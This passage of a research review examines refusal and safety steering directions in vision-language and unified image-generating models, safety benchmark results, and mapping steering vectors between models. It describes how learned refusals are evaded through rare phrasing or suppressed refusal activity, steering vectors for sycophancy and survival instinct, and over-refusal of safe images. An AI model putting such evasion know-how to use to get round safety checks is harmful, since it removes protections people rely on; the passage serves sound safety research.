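Molmo2 comes closest to the worked example. It refused nearly everything without re-centring, but with re-centring it refused unsafe pictures about nine times as often as safe ones. Re-centring makes the same subtraction for every picture, so it can't have added the information that distinguishes unsafe pictures from safe ones. The text direction must already have separated many of them, but with the wrong threshold.

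In Qwen3-VL, the text threshold already worked fairly well. Re-centring mainly made the model refuse less often, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed more unsafe pictures. The separation $d'$, calculated from the refusal rates in the table, was 3.1 without re-centring and 2.8 with it, so the model's ability to distinguish safe from unsafe pictures hardly changed.

In Gemma 3, re-centring lowered refusal of safe pictures but raised refusal of unsafe ones, which a change of threshold alone doesn't explain. It also raised MMMU-Pro accuracy from 17.2% to 26.6%. One possible reason is that re-centring changes the size of the push as well as the threshold. Without re-centring, the distance from an image's activation to the text averages includes the modality gap, so the push may be large enough to disrupt the model's answers.

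The near-total refusal of safe pictures at layer 10 of Gemma 3 is therefore poor evidence that the direction there contains no information about harm. A large component along the direction, shared by all pictures, would cause the same refusals even if harmful pictures lay further along it than safe ones.

### What Qwen3.5 can show

Qwen3.5 is the only one of the five models that Li and colleagues class as natively multimodal. Its results on pictures fall within the range of the others. Steering raised refusal of unsafe pictures by 28 points, slightly more than in Gemma 3 and much less than in Qwen3-VL. Qwen3.5 also refused the smallest share of safe pictures, 0.6%.

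Qwen3.5 refused only 5.3% of safe pictures even without re-centring, which suggests that its common image component may be small. With reasoning on, adding a blank image also did not make Qwen3.5-9B stricter, although it had plenty of room to become so. It refused 57.6% of risky-sounding harmless requests without an image and 52.2% with a blank one. However, Gemma 3 refused even fewer safe pictures without re-centring, so a low rate of false alarms is not specific to native models.

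The clearest difference is the damage to Qwen3.5's general ability. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU and from 35.6% to 24.5% on MMMU-Pro, while the other four models lost almost nothing. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, which understates a loss of a quarter to a third of the model's correct answers. A low refusal rate on safe photographs (0.6%) evidently doesn't guarantee that steering preserves accuracy on exam questions. MMMU-Pro accuracy was only 25.8% without re-centring, so re-centring isn't the cause.

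One jointly trained model, Qwen3.5, is enough to show that a refusal direction computed from text can work on images after joint training. But Qwen3.5 also differs from the other models in attention design and safety training, so we can't tell whether joint training makes this easier or harder, or whether it caused the loss of accuracy. The result is also weak evidence about Chameleon or Emu3, because Qwen3.5 still has an image encoder.

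### Vectors from the original text model

Two earlier studies suggested that directions from a language model can still work in a multimodal model that contains it. In *VLM-Guard*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed safety directions from harmful and harmless questions given to the language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B. They then strengthened these directions when the full model received an image, using a gate but no re-centring. The share of harmful requests that got harmful answers fell from 34% to 6% with a blank image attached, and from 72% to 6% when the request depended on both image and text. These rates don't measure refusals of harmless requests, which D'Incà and colleagues found to be the main problem.

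Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, provide cleaner evidence that vision-language models inherit directions from their text-only models, though not for harmful content. They took vectors from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and added them to PaliGemma 2 and Idefics3, the vision-language models built from them. In one test, PaliGemma 2 was given a yellow-orange image, and the team added Gemma 2's vector for "red" at the image positions. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most probable colour changed to orange and then to red. A direction from the text-only model could therefore change the colour that PaliGemma 2 reported for an image.

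For a more systematic test, the team averaged Gemma 2's and Llama 3.1's activations at words describing spatial relations, and subtracted the average for other words in the same sentences. Adding the resulting vector raised accuracy on questions about where objects are by 4.0 to 7.3 points, depending on the model. Each test had only 150 questions, so the largest gain was 11 more correct answers. The team then used the same layer and strength on five other data sets, with vectors computed in the same way for spatial relations or counting. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.6 points, or about 4.5 points without CLEVR, a set of counting questions about simple shapes.

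Gan and colleagues note that their method requires an earlier text-only version of the model from which to take a vector. Chameleon, Emu3 and Gemma 4 12B have no such version. Researchers can still compute a refusal direction by giving the multimodal model itself written requests, as D'Incà and colleagues did.

### Why one direction can be enough to trigger refusal

The steering results are compatible with Li and colleagues' conclusion that visual safety is diffuse and needs at least fifty directions, because the experiments test different things. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal, while removing directions tests how much of the model's refusal depends on them. Neither experiment shows whether one direction contains everything the model represents about harm.

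Suppose a model represents 50 kinds of harmful image along 50 directions, all at right angles to one another and to the refusal direction. Each harmful image adds 10 units along the direction for its kind and 1 unit along the refusal direction. Pushing activations along the refusal direction could make the model refuse all 50 kinds. But if researchers removed the refusal direction, the larger signals along the other 50 would remain, and a probe could still recognise every kind. Removing one of those 50 directions would hide only the kind it represents.

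The gaps in D'Incà and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. Even with steering, Gemma 3 captioned 57% of unsafe images and Qwen3.5 captioned 49%. Refusal rates also varied by type of harm. On video, Qwen3-VL refused 99% of requests about indiscriminate weapons but only 65% of those about sexual content. Some of these failures may come from steering that was too weak, but others could involve harm that the models barely represent along the text direction.

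The Cross-Architecture Audit shows that a direction can strongly affect refusal while containing little of the information that separates jailbreak images from benign ones. Linear probes on the full activation distinguished the two almost perfectly, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.99. Using only an activation's position along the average image shift gave 0.66, not far above chance. Yet subtracting that direction raised refusal by more than subtracting a random direction of the same size in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

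Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, found a similar split on harmless questions about photographs. When they told three models to abstain if uncertain, the models declined questions they had otherwise answered. Answered and declined cases were well separated along a refusal direction in Qwen3-VL but largely overlapped in Phi-3-Vision. Suppressing refusal-related activity nevertheless restored answers in all three models. Corrupting the image also changed the score of the first word of a refusal, so the image still affected the output when the model declined to answer.

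A refusal direction can control the answer without carrying the details of an image, so steering along it can override those details. *Steering to Say No* (2026) argues that changing text activations late in the prompt can override the image's contribution when the decision should depend on what the picture shows. It instead proposes learning how activations differ between images that call for refusal and images that don't. MARS does use the image to determine whether to steer, but only through the image's position along a direction learned from text.

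## Models that also generate images: whether one harmful concept serves both outputs

The refusal and steering experiments so far all measured text answers. A unified model, which can produce images as well as text, might represent violence along the same direction whether it reads a sentence or a photograph, but use different directions to write about violence and to draw it. Training it to refuse in text could then leave its ability to draw violent scenes intact. A harmless request can also produce a harmful image. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) gives the example of a request for a painting of a woman that results in nudity.

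### A refusal that follows the word

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, tested whether a refusal learned in text covers everything the model can draw. They used feet as a harmless stand-in for an unsafe concept, and first fine-tuned Janus-Pro to draw feet in response to a phrase that rarely appears online. They then trained it to refuse 110 requests for pictures of feet in more familiar wording, and to accept 110 ordinary requests. Both stages changed only the language model's weights.

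Over three training runs, the models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word but only 24% of those that used the rare phrase. Two of the three models never refused the rare phrase, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. When the team skipped the step that determines whether a model refuses, all three could still draw feet.

Aerni and colleagues conclude that unsafe concepts exist independently in different modalities, but their experiment supports a narrower claim. Janus-Pro learned the rare phrase only as an image prompt, and no training example explained it in words. To refuse, the model would have had to infer the phrase's meaning from what it had learned about generating images.

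In other experiments in the study, what models learned to draw carried over poorly to their written answers. The team trained Janus-Pro and a second model, Harmon, to draw 600 fictional people by name. Both drew features such as hair colour and glasses far more accurately than they could state them, and their written answers were close to guessing. Janus-Pro also learned made-up words for where a shape should go. It put the shape in the right place in about 97% of pictures, but did worse than chance when asked what the words meant.

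These models store what they learned in weights that they also use for text, so sharing a transformer doesn't make a concept available to both outputs. But a text-only model might also fail to extend a refusal from a familiar word to a rare synonym after only 110 examples. Without testing a text-only model this way, we can't tell how much of the 65-point gap comes from the difference between text and images.

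### Vectors that steer both outputs

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing between text and image generation for everyday concepts. They studied UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, which each use one set of weights to generate text tokens and discrete image tokens. For each of eight concepts, they computed one difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited images. They then added each vector to the activations of the tokens the model was generating, over a range of four layers (eight in Emu3.5).

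A language model judged whether the steered output showed more of the concept than the unsteered one. The team summarised its verdicts over all steering strengths as an area under the curve, AUC, and defined recovery for images as

$$\mathrm{Rec}_{\text{img}} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{text vector} \to \text{images})}{\mathrm{AUC}(\text{image vector} \to \text{images})} .$$

Recovery for text is the same ratio with the modalities swapped. A value of 1 means that the borrowed vector steers as well as the native one. These are averages over the three models and three layer ranges:

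| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Happy or sad | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Peaceful or chaotic | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Red or blue | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Vectors for most concepts transferred in both directions, though better from text to images. Vectors for size transferred poorly from images to text. Vectors for left and right almost never transferred, but they barely worked within their own modality either, so this result is little evidence about whether text and images share those concepts.

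Values above 1 make the transfer look stronger than it is. In the middle layers of Emu3.5 and Liquid, image vectors were poor at steering even images, with AUCs of 0.44 and 0.43 compared with 0.83 in UniAR, so the baseline for text vectors was low. Text vectors also needed greater steering strength. The team used a range of strengths for them that was 1.5 times as wide as for image vectors in UniAR and about three times as wide in the other two models.

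UniAR gives the most convincing result, with an average recovery of 0.84 on images and 0.74 on text in the middle layers. Its image tokens come from an encoder aligned with language, while those of Emu3.5 and Liquid are learned by reconstructing pixels. This may affect the depth at which image vectors become useful for text. A quarter of the way through the network, recovery on text was 0.96 in UniAR but only 0.46 in Emu3.5 and 0.37 in Liquid. At three quarters, it had risen to 0.87 in Emu3.5 and 0.91 in Liquid. The models also differ in size and training, so the image tokens are only one possible cause.

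Text and images stayed in separate regions throughout, as they do in Chameleon. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image was 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. The two modalities still partly shared a happy–sad direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.47 between the direction from text and the one from images.

Steering can also transfer when the directions differ. In the middle layers of Emu3.5, the text and image vectors for cleanness were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.01, yet the text vector recovered 89% of the image vector's effect. Several directions can apparently make a picture look cleaner, so successful transfer doesn't prove that a model stores the concept along a single direction. Vectors can also carry associations, as when one computed from formal and colloquial wording changed how formally people in UniAR's pictures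 were dressed.

Zeng and colleagues did not test any harmful concepts. Cleanness and chaos may be the most similar concepts they tested, because they are often spread over a whole scene, as violence can be. If violence behaved like them, a vector derived from text would steer generated images about as well as one derived from images, and a vector derived from images would have about 70% of the effect on generated text that one derived from text has.

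### Familiar concepts and newly learned ones

The two studies are compatible because they test different steps. Zeng and colleagues put the concept directly into the activations and checked whether the output responded. In the other study, Janus-Pro had to retrieve the concept from a phrase before generating an image. The concepts also differ in that happiness is common in both text and pictures, while Janus-Pro was exposed to the meaning of the rare phrase only through pictures. Familiar harms such as guns and blood are probably more like happiness in this respect, and coded terms or new extremist symbols more like the rare phrase.

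To find out what went wrong in Janus-Pro, one could compute a direction for feet from ordinary sentences and measure it while the model processes the rare phrase. A strong signal before the decision whether to refuse would mean that the model represented the concept but its refusal didn't depend on it. If the signal appeared only once image generation began, the text side probably never had access to the concept.

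Editing a model to change a fact in its text output often fails to change that fact in the images it generates. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of three unified models to teach them altered facts, such as that an apple is blue. Even in the case with the highest image accuracy, BLIP3o-4B began its written answer correctly for 76% of the edited facts but showed only 18.5% of them in its images. Making the edited models write out their reasoning before generating an image raised image accuracy by up to 18.6 points. Gao and colleagues link the failures to the path that carries text representations to the image generator.

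How tightly a model couples its two outputs therefore seems to matter. Kang et al. (2026) found that in models with a fully shared transformer and a single visual encoder, training a skill in either image understanding or generation improved the same skill in the other task. Loosely coupled models showed little or no such benefit. BAGEL, which has separate generation weights, fits this pattern. Zeng et al. cite earlier work in which its steering vectors transferred only from text to images. Liquid's vectors transferred both ways even though it began as a text model, so starting from a text model doesn't rule out sharing.

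*Uni-X* (Hao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when text and images share all of a model's weights, they pull those weights in conflicting directions during training, mainly in the shallow and deep layers. This fits the steering result that text vectors worked best on images in the middle layers of all three models, but not the result that image vectors worked best on text in early or late layers.

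*Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* describes a defence that builds a "harmful space" from paired harmful and safe prompts and removes it from the model's codebook of image tokens. If this removal alone made pictures safer, it would suggest that text and image tokens share some harmful structure. But the method also fine-tunes the codebook on safe image–text pairs, which could also make pictures safer.

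### Safety scores and safety training

Behavioural tests do use harmful requests. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark with 2,939 malicious queries across seven tasks. The tasks cover writing, drawing, editing pictures and answering questions about them. An answer counts as safe only if it is harmless both by itself and in light of the request. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for some of these models.

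| Model | Can make images | Safety-trained | All tasks it supports | Harmful writing requests | Harmful drawing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | yes | 98.1 | 98.1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | yes | 92.6 | 98.7 | – |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | no | yes | 84.5 | 97.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | no | no | 61.6 | 64.8 | – |
| Chameleon | yes, untested | yes | 99.3 | 99.8 | – |
| Janus-Pro | yes | no | 57.5 | 63.5 | 66.2 |
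| BAGEL | yes | no | 53.1 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
| Emu3 | yes | no | 38.8 | 17.3 | 70.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that combining understanding and generation tends to make models less safe. Their comparison is confounded, because the specialised models that score well had safety training and most of the open unified models did not.

Chameleon and Emu3 are both strict early-fusion models, yet Chameleon has the highest safety score of all 16 models and Emu3 the lowest. Early fusion therefore doesn't determine how safely a model behaves. But Chameleon also answered only 24.5% of MMBench questions correctly, the lowest result in the study, and its safety score covers only text answers because image generation was unavailable.

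DeepSeek-VL-Base is a better comparison for Janus-Pro than the safety-trained models. It starts from the same language model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base, and has no safety training either, but it can't make images. On the five tasks both models support, 61.6% of DeepSeek-VL-Base's answers were safe, compared with 56.0% of Janus-Pro's (calculated here from the published task results). DeepSeek-VL-Chat reached 84.5%. The gap between the two DeepSeek-VL models is about four times the gap between DeepSeek-VL-Base and Janus-Pro, though chat training changes more than safety.

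Building a unified model can damage the safety of the language model it is built on. Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful writing requests safely 98.1% of the time, but BAGEL, which is built on it, did so only 51.4% of the time. Peng and colleagues also found that the probability of opening with a refusal was 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and less than 0.01% in BAGEL. Learning to generate images is not necessarily the cause, because LLaMA-2-Chat lost much of its safety after training that only taught it to read images. Peng and colleagues likewise attribute the loss to the whole training process, in which developers generally add no new safety training.

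### What a harmful picture can mean

None of the open unified models refused any image request in Uni-SafeBench. Peng and colleagues attribute this to pipelines that go straight to image generation, with no step at which the model could reply in words. Such a model could represent the harm in a request and still have no way to decline it.

The images that count as safe are just as hard to interpret, because an image also counts as safe when the model fails to generate what the user asked for. BAGEL's images were safe for 82% of requests that threatened someone's privacy, but Peng and colleagues note that this may be because the model is bad at generating recognisable people.

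A second benchmark, *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models on 6,802 cases. The models did not include Chameleon or Emu3. It also found that open unified models often produce harmful content, but nearly all its other results differ from those of the first benchmark. The table compares the percentage of harmful outputs in the two benchmarks.

| Model | Writing, Uni-SafeBench | Writing, UniSAFE | Drawing, Uni-SafeBench | Drawing, UniSAFE |
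|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.3 | 48.7 | – | – |
| Janus-Pro | 36.5 | 50.3 | 33.8 | 64.1 |
| BAGEL | 48.6 | 54.5 | 36.4 | 66.8 |

Image generation is clearly less safe than text generation in UniSAFE, but in Uni-SafeBench it is slightly safer for Janus-Pro and much safer for BAGEL. The specialised model's advantage also nearly disappears in UniSAFE. One likely reason is that UniSAFE embeds the harmful element in an ordinary-looking context, while many of Uni-SafeBench's text requests extend AdvBench, a set of openly harmful instructions that safety-trained models refuse easily.

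Neither benchmark tests the same harm in both outputs. UniSAFE reuses scenarios across tasks, but it has one set of 781 for images and another of 1,226 for text. A higher rate of harmful output for images may therefore reflect the choice of scenarios. It may also reflect differences in ability, since a weak model can look safe because it fails to carry out the request.

Lee and colleagues also asked the models whether their own outputs were unsafe. Most agreed with outside judges about 60% of the time. This may not show that they even partly recognise the harm they produce, because a model would get the same score by always answering "unsafe" if 60% of its outputs were unsafe.

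Refusals from commercial systems are even weaker evidence of how a model represents harm. GPT-5 mostly refused requests for harmful writing in its own words. For image requests, every refusal from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 was a block by the surrounding system, possibly from a separate safety filter.

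## Moving steering vectors between models

Steering vectors from Gemma 2 worked in PaliGemma 2 without conversion because Google built PaliGemma 2 from Gemma 2. Models trained separately don't share a starting point, so a vector from one usually does nothing useful in another. A map between the two models' activation spaces can restore much of the effect. Researchers have shown this for emotions, objects and a few safety-related behaviours, but not yet for a strict early-fusion model.

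### The same concepts in different coordinates

A steering vector from one model can be the wrong length for another. Activations in Gemma 3 12B have 3,840 numbers, while those in Qwen3-VL-8B have 4,096. Even when the lengths match, the hundredth number in one model need not correspond to the hundredth in another. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, explain that one can multiply a layer's activations by an invertible matrix, build the inverse into the later layers and get a network that computes the same function. Most current models rescale the residual stream at each block's input, which limits the choice of matrix to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but the axes can still differ between training runs.

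Suppose models A and B have two-dimensional activations and represent two emotions as follows.

| Concept | Vector in model A | Vector in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Surprise | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The cosine between fear and surprise is 0.8 in both models, so the two concepts are related in the same way in each. But B's coordinates are A's rotated by 90 degrees, so the cosine between A's fear vector and B's is 0, as is the cosine between their surprise vectors. Adding A's fear vector to B would push B away from surprise rather than make it respond as if to fear, because A's fear vector, (1, 0), and B's surprise vector, (−0.6, 0.8), have a cosine of −0.6. In 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative, so an unconverted vector is more likely to have no particular effect.

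We can find the rotation using a picture that has nothing to do with fear. If the picture's activation is (2, 1) in A and (−1, 2) in B, the only rotation that takes A's activation to B's is 90 degrees counterclockwise. Applying that rotation to A's fear vector gives (0, 1), which is B's fear vector.

### Fitting a map on paired activations

With real models, researchers run thousands of inputs through both networks and store the activations in the rows of two matrices, $X_A$ and $X_B$, so that each pair of rows comes from the same input. After subtracting each matrix's average row, they look for the rotation that brings the two closest together:

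$$R = \arg\min_{R^\top R = I} \lVert X_A R - X_B \rVert_F , \qquad v_B = v_A R .$$

The condition $R^\top R = I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve lengths and angles. The solution is $R = PQ^\top$, where $P\,\Sigma\,Q^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of $X_A^\top X_B$.

A least-squares map drops that condition and can also stretch some directions more than others:

$$M = \arg\min_{M} \; \lVert X_A M - X_B \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert M \rVert_F^2 ,$$

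where the penalty $\lambda$ discourages fitting noise. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fit a map of this type together with an offset $b$, so that an activation $h$ in A corresponds to $hM + b$ in B. They then leave the offset out when they move a steering vector, because a steering vector is a change in an activation and the offset cancels:

$$\big((h+v)M + b\big) - \big(hM + b\big) = vM .$$

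*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) transfers steering vectors from small models to larger ones using a formula that keeps the constant offset. Every transferred vector therefore contains the same constant, whatever concept it represents.

Either type of map is reliable only along directions in which the fitting inputs vary. A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space fitted on 3,000 images is undetermined along at least 1,097 directions. If the fitting images contain almost no variation related to harm, the map may transfer most concepts well but still misplace a harm vector.

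### Emotion vectors in three vision-language models

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test on images. The team computed vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Ministral-3-8B. The examples came from seven sources: three collections of generated stories, two sets of real faces (AffectNet and RAF-DB), synthetic portraits and synthetic scenes.

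For each emotion $e$, the team averaged the activations about two-thirds of the way through the network and subtracted the average over all six emotions. They also removed the main directions along which neutral inputs vary:

$$v_e = \frac{(\mu_e - \bar\mu)(I - UU^\top)}{\lVert (\mu_e - \bar\mu)(I - UU^\top) \rVert} ,$$

where $\mu_e$ is the average for the emotion, $\bar\mu$ the average over the six, and the columns of $U$ are the neutral directions.

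Within a single model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31, but text vectors steered the model's reading of faces about as well as image vectors did. Between Ministral-3 and Qwen3-VL, the cosine similarity was close to zero for all seven sources.

Xing and colleagues then fitted a rotation on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, without using any emotion vectors or labels. For vectors computed from AffectNet faces, this raised the mean cosine between matching emotion vectors from near zero to 0.47. A rotation fitted on 3,000 neutral faces raised it to 0.70. With 100 pictures, the mean cosine was 0.14 for the ImageNet rotation and 0.38 for the neutral-face rotation.

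Fitting the rotation on the emotion vectors themselves would have been misleading. It gave a cosine of about 0.99, but replacing one model's vectors with random ones still gave 0.87, because in 4,096 dimensions a rotation can bring almost any six vectors close to any other six. A fairer test is to fit the rotation on five emotions and apply it to the sixth. The cosine then averaged 0.31, compared with roughly zero for random vectors, so the two models arrange the emotions similarly.

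### How well the moved vectors steer

For the steering test, the team added each vector at every image position while Qwen3-VL processed an image of a face and answered a question about how the person felt. They measured the change in the log-probability of the matching emotion word and the average change for the other five words. The table shows the results for vectors taken from Ministral-3, tested on AffectNet faces that Qwen3-VL had classified correctly.

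| Vector added to Qwen3-VL | Cosine with Qwen3-VL's own | Matching emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3, no map | 0.00 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ministral-3, random rotation | 0.02 | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| Ministral-3, ImageNet map | 0.47 | +3.33 | −0.45 |
| Ministral-3, neutral-face map | 0.70 | +4.11 | −0.77 |
| Qwen3-VL's own | 1.00 | +4.96 | −1.43 |

An increase of 3.33 multiplies the word's probability by about 28. Across the four transfers between Ministral-3 and the other two models, the ImageNet map preserved 52% to 67% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors, and the neutral-face map preserved 69% to 89% (calculated here from the published results). Faces probably work better because they vary in ways that matter for expressions, while ImageNet's animals and objects mostly don't. For harm vectors, the images used to fit the map may likewise need to include scenes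 resembling the harmful ones.

Steering vectors transferred between InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL without a map. Both have Qwen3-based language models, and their vectors already had a cosine similarity of 0.71 for images and up to 0.93 for text. InternVL3.5's image vectors raised the matching emotion in Qwen3-VL by 4.83 without the ImageNet map, but by only 3.89 with it. We can therefore infer little from this pair about independently trained models. Moving vectors between the two is closer to moving Gemma 2's vectors into PaliGemma 2.

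Cosine similarity was a poor guide to steering strength throughout. After the ImageNet map, Ministral-3's text vectors had a cosine of 0.29 with Qwen3-VL's, yet they raised the matching emotion by 3.01. The neutral-face map raised the cosine between InternVL3.5's image vectors and Qwen3-VL's from 0.71 to 0.83, but the moved vectors steered less strongly. Developers have to test a moved vector's effect on the model's behaviour to know whether it works.

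A higher log-probability doesn't always change the answer either. Qwen3-VL's own disgust vector made "disgusted" the model's answer for only 32 of 3,500 faces, while the vectors for the other five emotions succeeded on 14% to 60% of faces.

### A vector averaged over several models

The team also rotated the three models' vectors into a common space, averaged them over models and sources, and mapped the averages into Gemma 3, which had not been used to compute them. In Gemma 3 12B, the model's own vectors raised the matching emotion by 3.66 at a lower steering strength. The averaged vectors raised it by 3.59 with the neutral-face map and 3.35 with the ImageNet map, but did not suppress the other emotions. Results in the 27B model were similar.

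The averaged vectors steered Gemma 3 12B better than vectors from any single model, none of which raised the matching emotion by more than 2.90. This suggests that computing safety vectors in several models, aligning them and averaging them is a practical method. But the averages also draw on seven sources of examples, so the gain may come from the variety of stories and pictures as much as from the variety of models.

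### The examples matter more than the model

Xing and colleagues also compared how the six emotions relate to one another in each set of vectors. They ranked the 15 distances between pairs of emotions and correlated the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 when two models used the same source and 0.66 when one model used two different sources.

RAF-DB accounts for much of the disagreement. In all three models, the vectors from its faces place disgust near happiness and fear near anger. With the other sources, disgust usually lies near anger and fear near surprise.

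CKA gave the same ordering, with medians of 0.99 across models and 0.90 across sources, but it is less informative here because with only six vectors, even unrelated arrangements score highly. The published variance figures imply that shuffling the emotion labels would still give an average CKA of roughly 0.6 to 0.9.

Harm vectors could similarly depend on the examples used to compute them. Within one model, a vector computed from photographs of weapons might differ more from one computed from scenes of abuse than either vector differs between two models. Studies that compare fusion designs therefore need to use the same harmful and harmless pictures for every model. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a difference between data sets for a difference between architectures.

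### Steering transfer between text models

Researchers had already moved steering vectors between text models in 2025, mostly within one family. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted a least-squares map between the vectors that models use to score each possible next token. They matched 100,000 tokens between models that share a vocabulary, without running any inputs. The reasoning is that adding a token's scoring vector to the last layer's activation makes that token more likely, and the residual stream carries much of a change made in an earlier layer to the last layer.

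When steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 were added to the 8B version, the 8B model in most cases responded much as it did to its own vectors. The vectors covered seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, survival instinct and willingness to be corrected. Vectors for toxicity also worked between GPT-2 models of different sizes.

The Llama 3 tests measured behaviours by which of two written answers the model preferred, and they defined "refusal" broadly. For a question about whether God exists, the refusing answer is that the model has no personal beliefs, so the result is weak evidence about refusing dangerous requests. Lee and colleagues also found much less similarity between the token vectors of different Gemma 2 models, so a shared developer and vocabulary don't guarantee that such a map will work.

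*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) instead fitted linear maps between residual streams and used them to move steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. These vectors change the language of the answer.

Sadeghi and Becker later moved vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between model families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B), using a map fitted on neutral sentences. A stronger vector can look more effective simply because it disrupts the model more, so they scaled each vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect after the move than linear probes kept of their accuracy. However, nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria the team had set in advance.

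*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, in which Agarwal translated steering vectors between all 20 ordered pairs of five text models. The translated vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, which was not statistically significantly different from the 68.0% for the receiving model's own vectors. A baseline reached 65.7%, so the test barely distinguished good vectors from poor ones.

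Results for safety-related vectors are mixed. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) translated a sycophancy vector from Llama to Qwen using a dictionary of features learned from both models, and Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), refusal-related vectors from a small Llama model had strong effects in larger Llama models but weaker effects in Qwen, and the results depended heavily on the mapping method. Refusal may be harder to transfer than emotion because each developer trains it separately, while all models learn about fear and happiness from broadly similar data.

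### From words in one model to objects in another

Murphy and Brostow moved vectors from text-only models into the part of a vision-language model that processes images. They defined a word's vector by its effect on the output instead of by average activations. If $u_t$ is the vector that scores word $t$ at the end of the network, and $J_\ell$ describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters the final activations on average, then

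$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t$$

is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word.

The first experiment covered 17 language models from five families. A rotation fitted on 6,000 words mapped the vectors of 300 other words from one model into another. The experiment judged the match by the vectors' side effects on other words, since a vector for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". In late layers, the side effects of the rotated vectors correlated at 0.72 with those of the receiving model's own vectors. The best linear map reached 0.78, so a rotation transfers most of what any linear map can between these models.

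They then took the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" in Llama 3.1 8B, rotated it and added it to the image patches of a dog photograph inside Qwen3-VL-2B's encoder, and Qwen3-VL reported an elephant. Across 24 object pairs and four source models, the moved vectors changed the reported object in 87% of tests, compared with 99% for Qwen3-VL's own vectors. When they changed the patches in only one half of a picture of two dogs, the model reported the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests.

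In a comparison that used the same 512 words for fitting, vectors defined by their effect on the output changed the object in 80% of tests, while vectors based on average patch activations did so in 41%. Difference-in-means vectors, the usual choice in safety research, also come from average activations, so an output-based definition might transfer better between a text model and an image encoder. It would need a suitable output, though, and no single word that the model can produce stands for harm the way "elephant" stands for the animal.

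Some transfer is possible without training on paired text and images. Rotated word vectors also worked in image classifiers that had never processed text, but they had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own vectors.

### Across model families, but not across fusion designs

Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Ministral-3 and Gemma 3 all have image encoders. The emotion results therefore show that vectors can move between families of vision-language models, but not that they can move between fusion designs. Sadeghi and Becker came somewhat closer to comparing fusion designs by including the jointly trained Qwen3.5-9B, but that model also has an image encoder, and they tested it only on text.

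Moving a vector into Chameleon or Emu3 could fail even if the models share the concept. Xing and colleagues averaged activations over all image positions and added vectors at all of them. In Chameleon, a map fitted on that average might miss the end-of-image token, which matters most. Choosing a layer is also harder, because the layer two-thirds of the way through an encoder-free model may not correspond to the layer at the same relative depth in a model with an encoder.

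A fair test would fit maps at several positions and layers, then compare transfer from Qwen3-VL to Emu3 with transfer from Qwen3-VL to Ministral-3. If only the transfer to Emu3 failed, even with the best position and layer, plausible causes would include fusion design, training data and image codes.

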